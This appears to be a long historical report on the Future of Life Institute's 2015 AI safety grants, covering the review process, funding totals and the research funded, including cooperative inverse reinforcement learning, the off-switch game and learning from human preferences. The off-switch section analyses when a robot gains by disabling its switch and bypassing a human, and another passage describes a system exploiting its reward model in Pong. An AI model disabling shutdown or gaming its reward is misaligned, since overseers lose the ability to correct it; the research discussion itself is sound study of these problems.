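The institute capped overhead at 15 percent. Many American research universities charge federal grants overhead of 50 percent or more of a project's direct costs. If the cap applied to direct costs in the same way, a $250,000 grant left about $217,000 for research (250,000 ÷ 1.15). With overhead at 50 percent, a federal agency would have paid about $326,000 for the same work.

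The cap left more of the money for research, but professors first had to persuade their universities to accept it. Open Philanthropy reported that some applicants did not know whether or when to negotiate this with their institutions.

The Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid the grants from a donor-advised fund, an arrangement that FQXi also used. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, which legally owns the money, while the donor or someone the donor chooses recommends how to spend it. The institute collected applications, organized the reviews and recommended the winners, which is why its lists describe the sums as "recommended" amounts. The foundation then checked the recipients and sent the money to their universities. The arrangement suited an organization of volunteers because the foundation's staff handled payments and most of the contact with university administrators.

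### From 300 applications to 37

The institute did not know how many people would apply at such short notice. On 30 March, *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) reported about 300 applications requesting about $100 million in total. The *2015 Annual Report* (Future of Life Institute, 2016) gave the total as $105 million, an average of $350,000 per application. The institute planned to spend about $6 million.

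An initial proposal consisted of a summary, a budget description of up to 200 words and a résumé. Expert reviewers used these to choose about the strongest quarter of applicants, or about 75, for the second round. With so little to read, they could judge a project's topic and its leader's record more easily than its methods.

The institute then emailed the finalists, urging them to do whatever they could to lower their budgets. It expected "a much higher success rate" for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 ones, and another significant increase for $100,000 projects. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that helped create Open Philanthropy, reproduces the email in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015).

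A full proposal took much more work than an initial one. It required a research plan of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a center, a detailed budget, a summary for lay readers and three suggested referees. Outside experts reviewed the proposals confidentially. The panel then met in late June to rank them and could adjust their budgets. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, called the review "grueling".

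About one in eight applications to the AI competition succeeded. Most rejections came in the first round, and roughly half of the applicants who reached the second round won a grant. FQXi's 2013 physics competition was somewhat easier to win. It also funded 37 projects, but from 211 applications, or more than one in six, according to the University of Waterloo's *IQC researchers awarded FQXi grant* (2013).

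### Why Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000

Open Philanthropy followed the competition from the start. It had made risks from AI a priority in March 2015, and it wanted to know whether good proposals would go unfunded. Howie Lempel, its program officer for global catastrophic risks, read the initial proposals with Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising ones. Around May, Open Philanthropy told the institute to expect at least $1 million. After attending the panel meeting, it settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had put in its strongest group. Good Ventures, the foundation that created Open Philanthropy with GiveWell, dates the award to August in its record *Future of Life Institute*.

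Open Philanthropy considered the applicants as much as their projects, and worried that talented researchers who wrote long proposals and were rejected might feel demoralized and give up on AI safety research. Musk had capped his contribution to this round at $6 million, so Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the institute could have funded the extra projects without its grant.

Musk's requirement of equal yearly spending created another problem, because applicants could ask for one, two or three years of support and generally wanted the same amount each year. If every winner had a three-year project, the institute would spend $2 million a year and use all of the money. But if $500,000 of the first year's money went to one-year projects, the remaining projects would cost only $1.5 million in each of the next two years. The institute would then spend $5 million in total, leaving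 $1 million unspent.

Open Philanthropy's money did not have this restriction, so it could pay for shorter projects. Lempel also helped redesign about ten budgets, in some cases by spreading a short project over a longer period. Because of the way the institute received its money, it issued most multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, and a committee had to approve each renewal. Grantees later told Open Philanthropy that this made it harder to plan research and hire people.

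Open Philanthropy later estimated that about eight of the 37 winners were below the funding cutoff when it decided to contribute. The size of its contribution is consistent with this, since eight average project grants would have cost $1,189,000, almost exactly what it gave. Some of the eight might still have won without this money if the panel had cut other budgets to make room for them.

### Dario Amodei and the panel

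Amodei joined the first-round review panel and argued for 11 proposals to advance, ten of which did. Open Philanthropy had the impression, but was not certain, that these ten would not have advanced without Amodei's support. Four of the ten won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two either withdrew or were rejected.

Open Philanthropy took the four grants as a sign that Amodei's involvement was useful. If the ten proposals really were about to be eliminated, the first round also seems to have been imprecise, because 40 percent of them won grants in the second round, not far below the rate of about 50 percent for all finalists. Ten proposals are too few to prove much, but some of the roughly 225 applicants rejected in the first round could probably have won grants with a similar advocate.

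Outsiders could not easily judge the panel because the institute kept the identities of its outside reviewers confidential, as funders usually do. There were 16 grant reviewers, according to the annual report. The institute described the first-round reviewers as experts in AI, law and economics, mostly professors. Open Philanthropy's advisers learned that some applicants were concerned about who was on the panel.

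Organizers, funders and winners knew one another well. Dewey, an author of the priorities document, was heavily involved in running the competition while working at the Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom, who directed that institute, won the largest grant. The two largest project grants went to Russell and Rossi, who both sat on the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board. GiveWell disclosed that, among the analysts who took part in the decision on Open Philanthropy's grant, one was a friend and former coworker of Dewey, and two others shared a house with Soares, MIRI's director.

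None of this shows that the panel treated anyone unfairly. Russell was a likely winner in any competition on the subject, and in 2015 it would have been hard to find people who understood AI safety and did not know the applicants. Open Philanthropy, which saw the proposals and the panel's written reports, thought the decisions were based on quality and did not unduly favor mainstream academics or existing safety institutes. Its opinion is the best informed on record, but Open Philanthropy had its own ties to the applicants.

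### How much the institute awarded

Published totals for the 37 grants range from $6.5 million to $7.1 million. The Future of Life Institute announced "about $7 million" in July 2015. Its annual report gives a total of $7.1 million, but the amounts listed there add up to $6,704,830. The institute's current page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million.

The higher figures are probably the money available, since Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 add up to $7,186,000. The lowest may be what the institute eventually paid, because it had told applicants that it would probably reduce or not renew some grants after reviewing their annual reports. The list of individual amounts is the best guide to what the panel decided in 2015.

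Bostrom's center received $1,500,000, the top of the advertised range. Four grants for conferences and education came to $448,807. The average for the 32 project grants is therefore:

$6,704,830 − $1,500,000 − $448,807 = $4,756,023

$4,756,023 ÷ 32 ≈ $148,626

The advertised range for these grants was $100,000 to $500,000, but ten of the 32 were below $100,000. The smallest, Sotala's, was $20,000, and the largest, Russell's, was $342,727. Seven winners received exactly $200,000, which suggests that they or the panel had rounded their budgets to a target.

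The institute had also published a rough estimate of how it would divide the money among fields. The table compares that estimate with the actual awards, grouped by field based on their titles and summaries.

| Field | Expected share | Amount awarded | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science (25 projects) | 50% | $4,031,833 | 60% |
| Policy and forecasting (the center and 3 projects) | 20% | $1,768,980 | 26% |
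| Law, ethics and economics (4 projects) | 15% | $455,210 | 7% |
| Education and conferences (4 grants) | 15% | $448,807 | 7% |

Some projects could go in more than one row. Vincent Conitzer of Duke University and Daniel Weld each received $200,000 to build ethical judgment or constraints into AI systems. If their projects count as ethics, computer science's share falls to 54 percent, and the share for law, ethics and economics rises to 13 percent. CSER had reported in January that computer science would get more than half, and it still does under this count.

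The center accounts for most of the excess in policy. The institute had expected to spend 20 percent of the planned $6 million, or $1.2 million, on the whole field, and the center alone received more than that. The institute had said that the division would depend on the number and quality of applications, and it promised no field a minimum. Law, ethics and economics still received little. The only award for an economic study was $76,318 to Michael Webb of Stanford, although the priorities document begins with economics.

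### Small budgets and missing applicants

Open Philanthropy was pleased with the competition overall and described its complaints as minor. Some applicants had said they couldn't tell which kinds of research were eligible. Open Philanthropy thought the schedule was too compressed, and that the institute should have taken more advice from people who had run grant competitions in AI. It also felt that the institute, which was hoping for funding from Open Philanthropy, had not always pointed out problems. After the first round, the institute gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many proposals were of high quality, but when Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied.

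The organizers have a good defense on most of these points. Some confusion about eligibility was unavoidable in the first competition on a new subject, as Open Philanthropy acknowledged. A slower schedule would have allowed better planning, but the institute was trying to use the attention the letter had attracted. Open Philanthropy also admitted a mistake of its own, a misunderstanding over the press release, which it had expected to have more time to review.

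The pressure to cut budgets was a more serious problem. An average project grant spread over three years comes to about $49,500 a year. Open Philanthropy was surprised to find later that many of the three-year projects had around $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost. To get grants of this size, finalists had to write up to 15 pages and negotiate a low overhead rate. Several told Open Philanthropy that they were considering withdrawing. They stayed, but some applicants with strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason, but it had not been able to ask them.

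Small grants did let the institute support more people. At the average request of $350,000, the money for project grants would have paid for 13 teams instead of 32. Nobody knew in 2015 which approaches to AI safety would work, which was a good reason to try many. The institute also told finalists that a small grant could help them win a larger one later.

A grant can also help a researcher's career by showing that other experts take the work seriously. Aguirre made this argument for FQXi in 2006, after a reader objected that small grants would not protect young scientists whose risky projects failed, but he conceded that FQXi could only reduce that risk. The AI grants could also only reduce it. They could give a professor a reason to try the subject for a while, but few were large enough to support a doctoral student through an entire degree.

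Open Philanthropy also thought that the winning projects included too little deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, and that the withdrawals might partly explain this. Only one of the 37 project titles, Fuxin Li's at the Georgia Institute of Technology, mentions deep networks. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had all signed the letter, but none of them led a winning project. This gap looks worse today than in 2015, because the most capable AI systems now all rely on deep learning. However, the panel could choose only from the proposals it received, and several winners worked on problems that also affect neural networks, such as detecting when a system is likely to be wrong. The institute had also reserved about $4 million of Musk's gift for whichever areas proved most promising.

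## Teaching machines what people want: the projects of Stuart Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano

Three of the 37 grants funded research on how a machine could learn what people want, so that a programmer would not have to specify it. Russell received $342,727 at Berkeley, Owain Evans $227,212 at Oxford, and Paul Christiano, a doctoral student at Berkeley, $50,000. The three grants totaled $619,939, about 9 percent of the money the panel awarded. Open Philanthropy considered the projects different approaches to one question, and thought early attempts to answer it could inform later work if advanced AI systems turned out to need some internal representation of human values.

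### Inferring goals from behavior

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the system searches for the behavior that earns the most reward. This can fail when the reward function leaves out something people value. In *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, Kumar (2016) gave the example of a household robot whose owner asks for a high-protein dinner but has forgotten to buy meat. The robot might cook the cat, because nobody told it that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value.

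In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes someone's behavior and infers which reward function that person is maximizing. Russell described the idea in 1998 and developed algorithms for it with Andrew Ng in 2000.

Suppose a commuter drives 20 minutes on back roads every morning to avoid a toll road that takes 15 minutes and costs $2. If the commuter cares only about time and money and chooses rationally, saving five minutes must be worth less than $2, so the commuter values time at less than $24 an hour. This choice gives only an upper limit. Further choices would narrow the range, but many reward functions usually fit the same behavior.

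The conclusion also depends on the assumption that people know their options and act on their preferences. A commuter who has never heard of the toll road, or who means to try it but never gets around to it, would take the same route every morning, and the $24 limit would then be wrong.

### Russell's cooperative game

In his grant application, Russell proposed to develop a "cooperative, game-theoretic extension" of inverse reinforcement learning. He and his co-authors published the result in June 2016, nine months after the first payments were due. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two flaws in using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to give a robot its goals.

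One flaw is that a robot copying a person's reward function ends up with the person's desires. A robot that watches someone in the morning should learn that the person wants coffee, but should not want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot a permanent goal of maximizing the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person is doing the task as well as possible, as if nobody were watching. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher slows down, points out where the spare coffee is, and shows what to do if the pot has been on the hot plate too long, while a good student asks questions and tries it. The standard method doesn't allow for deliberate teaching, or for the learner's questions and practice.

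Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore described the situation as a game with two players, a human and a robot. At the start, chance determines the state of the world and a number or list of numbers, θ, that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot knows only how likely each value is. In every round, both players see the state, choose an action and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ, and the world moves to a new state. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to find out what θ is and the human has a reason to teach the robot, without anyone having to program teaching or learning as a separate goal.

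The best solution is the pair of strategies that earns the most reward on average. In general, computing such a pair for two players with private information is extremely slow, but this game is easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot needs only the current state and the probabilities it now assigns to the values of θ, not the whole history of play.

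Even so, only small games were practical to solve in 2016. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), which Russell also co-wrote, reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. In the paper's larger games, the human's best strategy still included teaching.

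### Paperclips and staples

An example from the 2016 paper shows why demonstrating a task perfectly can be a poor way to teach a robot what a person wants. A human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and the robot initially considers all values equally likely. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

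Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human likes staples slightly more. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, which are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, while one of each is worth 1. The robot expects expert behavior, so it concludes that θ is below 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that its best response is to act as if θ were the average of the values it still considers possible, here 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot interprets this as a sign of nearly balanced preferences, the robot makes 50 of each.

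| Human makes | Value | Robot makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.10 from the robot's better-informed choice.

The same comparison shows when teaching is worthwhile. Making only staples yields 92 of them, worth 92(1 − θ), while the balanced option is always worth 51. The two are equal when θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, or about 0.554. In the best solution, the human therefore makes one of each whenever θ lies between those limits. The expert does so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

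The example shows that expert demonstrations are not always best, but the gain from departing from them is tiny in this game. Averaged over all values of θ, the total rises from 69 to about 69.3, because most people in the game have clear preferences and the expert's demonstration conveys them well enough.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea on a task where the benefit could be larger. A robot moved around a grid in which some areas were worth more than others. The human steered for the first half of the time while the robot observed. The experimenters then placed the robot at a random point and let it steer itself. They compared two kinds of demonstrator, an expert and a teacher, on the same 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The expert went straight to the most valuable area and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that area was. The teacher accepted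 a somewhat lower reward to visit other valuable areas too. Robots that had watched the teacher estimated the preferences more accurately and later lost less reward, whether the preferences had three components or ten.

However, the "human" in this experiment was an algorithm that planned its route using knowledge of how the robot learned. The study therefore shows that teaching helps when the teacher understands the learner, but it did not test whether ordinary people would teach this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a related gap in the theory. The best pair of strategies assumes that both players follow a plan fixed in advance, which they called clearly infeasible in reality.

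A follow-up test varied how rational the robot expected its teacher to be. The robot did best when it expected a competent but imperfect teacher. It learned nothing when it expected random behavior, and it did worse when it expected perfection, because many preferences lead to the same perfect route.

### The off switch

The priorities document warned that a system pursuing a fixed task has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. A second paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), used the cooperative game to look for conditions under which this reason disappears.

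The robot is considering an action without knowing U, the action's value to the human. It can act immediately and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose the robot assigns a 70 percent probability to U = 10 and a 30 percent probability to U = −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, and the human knows what U is and chooses rationally, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The robot gains 3 by leaving the switch alone, because the human's decision contains information the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever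 the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The advantage of waiting disappears as the robot becomes certain. If it is sure that U = 10, waiting for a perfectly rational human yields 10, the same as acting immediately. Even a slight chance that the human will press the switch by mistake then makes waiting worse than acting.

Human error also matters when the robot is uncertain. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting in the example is worth 7(1 − e) − 3e = 7 − 10e. When e exceeds 0.3, this is less than 4, so the robot does better by going ahead. People would sometimes want it to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child a large red off switch.

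For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derived a formula for the incentive to wait:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's real value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the human's judgment, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if the human pressed the switch at random. The robot defers when the first term is larger.

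The robot calculates all of this from its own model, which may be wrong. If the robot in the example believes the human errs 40 percent of the time, it concludes that waiting is worth 7 − 4 = 3 and bypasses the human, even if the human really errs 5 percent of the time and waiting is worth 6.5. Its beliefs about the action can also mislead it. A programming mistake that makes it certain that a harmful plan is good also removes its reason to wait. This is the main objection to the result, and a serious one, because people most need an off switch when they have made a design mistake.

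*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the assumption easier to see by treating the problem as a formal game of incomplete information. Both players know the probability distribution from which the action's value is drawn. In practice, nobody can give a robot the correct distribution over what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to future work. They also noted that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with another source might do better to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

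Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem, because a robot with no idea what people want cannot choose a useful plan to propose. In simulations, exaggerating the robot's uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered the value it produced, and the loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The result still improved on earlier work. MIRI's researchers had tried to adjust a robot's goals so that it would not resist shutdown, but had at best made it indifferent between disabling its switch and shutting itself down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a positive reason for a robot to accept correction, and showed that this reason depends on how well the robot models people.

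### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy awarded the university $5,555,550 over five years to launch a center under Russell's leadership, according to the foundation's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. It hoped the center would help establish AI safety as an academic field and make it easier for researchers to learn and work on. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, named Open Philanthropy as the main funder. Its award was about 16 times the size of Russell's grant from the Future of Life Institute, so the institute was not the center's financial founder.

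The smaller grant supported earlier work. Kumar's list of the project's activities includes a graduate course, "Human-Compatible AI", which Russell taught in spring 2016 to about 20 doctoral students from several disciplines and five undergraduates. The participants went on to hold weekly meetings on the subject. The list also includes a three-week series of talks in May and June. By the time Open Philanthropy made its award, Russell had a research agenda, a first theoretical result and a group of interested students.

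Open Philanthropy might well have funded Russell anyway. Its staff had interviewed him in early 2014, before the open letter existed, and he was already one of the best-known professors in AI. The 2015 grant most likely gave the center a faster start.

Some version of this research would probably have gone ahead without the Future of Life Institute's grant. Both papers' acknowledgments list the institute as one of several funders. The paper on the cooperative game also lists the new center, an industry-backed program at Berkeley on automated driving, and two sources of American defense research money. Hadfield-Menell had a fellowship from the National Science Foundation.

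The center outlasted its initial five years of funding. Evans, whose 2015 grant supported separate work at Oxford, still listed an affiliation with the center in September 2025.

### Learning from people who make mistakes

Evans planned to build algorithms that could infer preferences from people who do not always choose rationally. According to the summary that the Future of Life Institute published with the awards, existing algorithms assumed that people plan optimally, but people often plan routes less well than Google Maps does, and they also procrastinate and act on impulse. Evans also planned to ask whether a machine could ever learn all human values by this kind of inference.

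A learner can allow for mistakes by treating them as random. If someone chooses the better option nine times out of ten, the tenth choice has little effect on the estimate of their preferences. But many human mistakes are systematic. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) gave the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that treats errors as random will infer that this person likes smoking. It may accurately predict that the person will keep smoking and still be wrong about what they value.

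Evans and colleagues modeled two causes of systematic mistakes: false beliefs and a pattern of impatience called hyperbolic discounting. In their model, a person who must wait d units of time for a reward divides its value by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and time in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow only 110/2 = 55, so the person takes the $100. Offered the same choice 30 days ahead, the person compares 100/31 ≈ 3.23 with 110/32 ≈ 3.44 and prefers to wait for the $110. Thirty days later, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

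Evans and colleagues called people with this pattern sophisticated if they expect to change their minds and naive if they don't. They illustrated the difference with two imaginary people, Alice and Beth, who both want to eat at a vegetarian café. The shortest route there passes a donut store.

Suppose the café is worth 15 to each of them and the donut store 10, and the discount applies to each step of the walk. At the start, the store is four steps away and the café six, so the café has a slightly higher discounted value, 15/7 ≈ 2.1 compared with 10/5 = 2.0. One step from the store, with the café still three steps away, the donuts have the higher value, 5 compared with 3.75. Alice, who is naive, sets out for the café by the shortest route and ends up eating donuts. Beth, who is sophisticated, foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids it.

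A learner that assumes people are rational can only explain the two walks as random error. If Alice had wanted donuts all along, she would have gone to another branch of the same chain, which is closer to the starting point. Beth would have had no reason to take a detour if she wanted the café.

Evans and colleagues' model compares many possible people. Each has a set of preferences, beliefs about which restaurants are open, a degree of impatience, a level of random error and a type (naive, sophisticated or perfectly consistent). For each person, the model calculates how likely the observed walk would be, then uses Bayes' rule to find which people are most probable. The result is often ambiguous, as it should be. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have been avoiding donuts or going for noodles without knowing about the closure.

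In one example, someone chooses donuts twice and the café once, taking a longer route to reach the café. A learner that allows only random error infers a preference for donuts. The model gave a 59 percent probability that the person preferred the café, because the detour made sense only as an attempt to avoid temptation.

Evans and colleagues then showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 27 of them (54 percent) also inferred a preference for the café. They reported that a majority agreed with the model, but a split of 27 to 23 is too close to show what most people would conclude. The result does suggest that many people do more than count choices.

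Two other experiments provide better support. In one, 120 people saw evidence that Alice and Beth both liked the café, then rated possible explanations for their walks. They gave the highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the other, 71 people without that evidence wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest.

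Alice and Beth are fictional, so none of these experiments checked an inference against what a real person wanted. Evans and colleagues compared the model's guesses with another set of guesses, and listed a better standard of comparison and more realistic settings as priorities for further work.

The approach also requires the programmer to know in advance which mistakes people make. This model can recognize impatience and false beliefs because it includes them. It would misread any bias left out, just as the simpler learner misreads smoking. A Future of Life Institute article on Evans's later work with Andreas Stuhlmüller reported that, for similar reasons, some researchers feared inverse reinforcement learning could never tell good values from bad ones. In the article's example, people value eight hours of sleep a night but regularly get less, partly because they also value their work and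 children. An observer who sees only how little they sleep cannot easily tell a considered trade-off from a bad habit.

The grant's role is clearer here than in Russell's project. The paper credits grant 2015-144846 from the Future of Life Institute for the work of all three authors, although two American military research funders also supported the Stanford side. The paper appeared in December 2015, three months after the first payments were due, so the work had probably started before the money arrived. Evans and Stuhlmüller later turned the method into a free online textbook, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, written with two co-authors. Readers can run and change its models of biased decision makers in a web browser.

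Evans stayed in the field. His résumé, Evans (2020), lists a postdoctoral position at the Future of Humanity Institute from 2015 to 2017 and then a permanent research position there, working on human preferences and safe reinforcement learning. He now directs Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley. *Owain Evans*, a profile from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, describes the group as an independent nonprofit and credits him with mentoring more than 30 junior researchers.

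Evans's subject has changed almost completely. The recent papers on his website are about large language models. One shows that further training on a narrow task can make a model misaligned much more broadly, and another that a model can pass on behavioral traits through hidden signals in the data it generates. Neither uses inverse reinforcement learning. The 2015 grant helped support him early in his career, before he became prominent in AI safety, but his title at the time, "FHI-Amlin Postdoctoral Research Fellow", suggests that another sponsor paid for at least part of his position.

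### Christiano's absent overseer

Christiano's grant was the smallest of the three and funded the most speculative proposal. Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) records that its staff had consulted him about risks from AI in May 2015, before the panel met, so people concerned about those risks already knew of him.

Paul Christiano's summary, on the Future of Life Institute's page *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), describes a trade-off between safety and speed. A person who approves every decision a machine makes can keep it safe, but this becomes slow and expensive as the machine takes on more work. A machine that pursues a goal without supervision is fast, but dangerous if the goal is wrong or incomplete. As a compromise, Christiano proposed a machine that would act on a prediction of what its human operator would have done if involved.

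For example, a program that answers a company's email overnight could wake the manager before sending each reply, or it could aim to close as many complaints as possible. Under Christiano's proposal, it would draft several replies, predict how the manager would rate each one after thinking about it carefully, and send the one with the highest predicted rating. Christiano called such systems approval-directed.

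Russell's robot and Christiano's program learn different things from people. Russell's robot estimates what a person values and can then choose any plan that serves those values, including one the person would not have understood. Christiano's program chooses actions that the person would endorse, which reduces its performance somewhat. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, even when better moves exist. But a mistake in the setup should do less damage. If a tired overseer gives careless ratings, the program works carelessly, whereas a program with a slightly wrong goal may work hard and skillfully against its users.

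Christiano used the example of a machine deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1 percent chance of collapsing to show why even simple ratings need care. Suppose the overseer knows whether the bridge is sound and always rates the best option 1 and every other option 0. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the machine crosses, risking disaster to save a few minutes. If the overseer instead rates the detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge is sound, because it adds only a few minutes, the machine takes the detour.

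Christiano's summary named two larger problems. The machine might predict its operator wrongly, and its work might be too complicated for the operator to judge. The second problem gets worse as machines improve, because a machine that searches through enough possible actions may find one that looks excellent to the operator but is harmful.

His proposed answer, in Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, was to increase the abilities of the overseer and the machine together. A person who thinks for a long time can supervise a machine slightly smarter than the person. That machine can help supervise a slightly smarter one, and so on. The plan depends on every step preserving what the original person wanted, since a small error at one step could carry over to all later steps.

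### From video clips to chatbots

Christiano's best-known work on learning from people, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), appeared in June 2017. He wrote it with researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Shane Legg, who had helped to organize the San Juan conference, and Dario Amodei, who had reviewed applications for the grants. According to Filan (2021), Christiano went to OpenAI after finishing his doctorate that year and eventually ran its team on aligning language models.

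The method trains a system to do things that people can recognize but cannot easily demonstrate or define. The system tries out behavior, and a person watches pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving every moment of behavior a score. If the scores in two clips add up to r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

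e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

With totals of 2 and 1, for instance, the probability is about 73 percent. The system then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize the predicted score, while the person keeps comparing new clips and the reward model keeps improving.

Christiano and colleagues tested this on tasks with known scoring rules, which they hid from the system. With 700 human comparisons, the system did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as one that could see the real score. Results on seven Atari video games, with 5,500 comparisons, were mixed. The system beat ordinary reinforcement learning at Enduro, a driving game, because people rewarded any progress toward passing another car, but it never got past the first level of Qbert. Christiano's team also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour, though nobody had a scoring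 rule for backflips.

People had to judge less than 1 percent of what the system did, which made the method affordable. The paper estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing in the same training run.

One of their tests showed how the method can fail. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The system was exploiting a reward model that had captured only part of what people wanted.

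Like Christiano's 2015 proposal, the 2017 system learns to predict a person's judgment so that the person does not have to be present for every decision. But it plans ahead to collect as much predicted reward as it can, which is closer to pursuing a goal than to choosing individually approved actions. And because a backflip is easy for anyone to recognize, the system does not address work that is too complicated for a person to judge.

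No document connects the grant to the paper. The acknowledgments mention support from OpenAI and DeepMind but do not name the Future of Life Institute as a funder. The institute's page on the grant gives the amount and the summary but lists no results, whereas Kumar's page on Russell lists papers, a course, workshops and lectures. Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) while still at Berkeley, may have used the grant to work out ideas that he later took to OpenAI. That is plausible but undocumented, and $50,000 would have paid for little more than part of a student's time.

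The paper's connection to the other two projects is loose but better documented. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their method could be seen as a special case of Russell's cooperative game in which the human can only state preferences. They also thanked Evans and Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, for reading a draft. But they said their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and co-authors from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of collecting comparisons was close to one from 2012. These earlier methods all predate the open letter. Christiano and colleagues' main contribution was to make the approach work with deep learning, and two companies paid for that work.

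The path from the 2017 paper to chatbots is easier to trace. Christiano's *Publications* lists a 2019 paper that applied human preferences to language models and a 2020 paper that used them to train models to write better summaries. People now compared two pieces of text instead of two video clips. Amodei co-authored both papers, and Long Ouyang, who had won a 2015 grant for an unrelated project, co-authored the second. In 2022 Ouyang was the lead author of OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, which used the same method to train a language model to follow instructions. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a closely related model, later that year.

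Christiano also returned to the harder problem he had described in his grant summary, how to supervise work that people cannot judge unaided. In 2021 he, Ouyang and others at OpenAI trained a model to summarize whole books by summarizing short passages and then summarizing the summaries. A person could check each step without having read the book.

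## Machine learning that knows when it may be wrong: the Stanford and Oregon State projects

Russell, Evans and Christiano worked on what a machine should aim for. But a machine with the right aim can still do harm if it misjudges its situation and nobody notices. Two other grants, to Percy Liang at Stanford University and Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State University, paid for research on this problem.

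### Models that fail silently

Suppose a hospital trains a program on labeled scans, tests it on scans held back from training, and finds that 95 percent of its diagnoses are right. A second hospital with a different scanner installs the program, and the accuracy falls to 70 percent. The program still gives a diagnosis for every scan, often with high confidence. The staff cannot easily detect the drop, because measuring accuracy requires the correct diagnoses, which they were relying on the program to provide. Researchers call such a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on "distribution shift".

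A low average error rate can also mislead. In *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning* (2017), their slides for a Future of Life Institute workshop, Liang, Steinhardt and Khani pointed out that even if a model is wrong on only 1 percent of inputs, an adversary will look for those inputs. A system that searches for the best outcome may find them too. For example, a route planner that compares thousands of routes is likely to pick one that looks excellent only because the model has underestimated the traffic on it.

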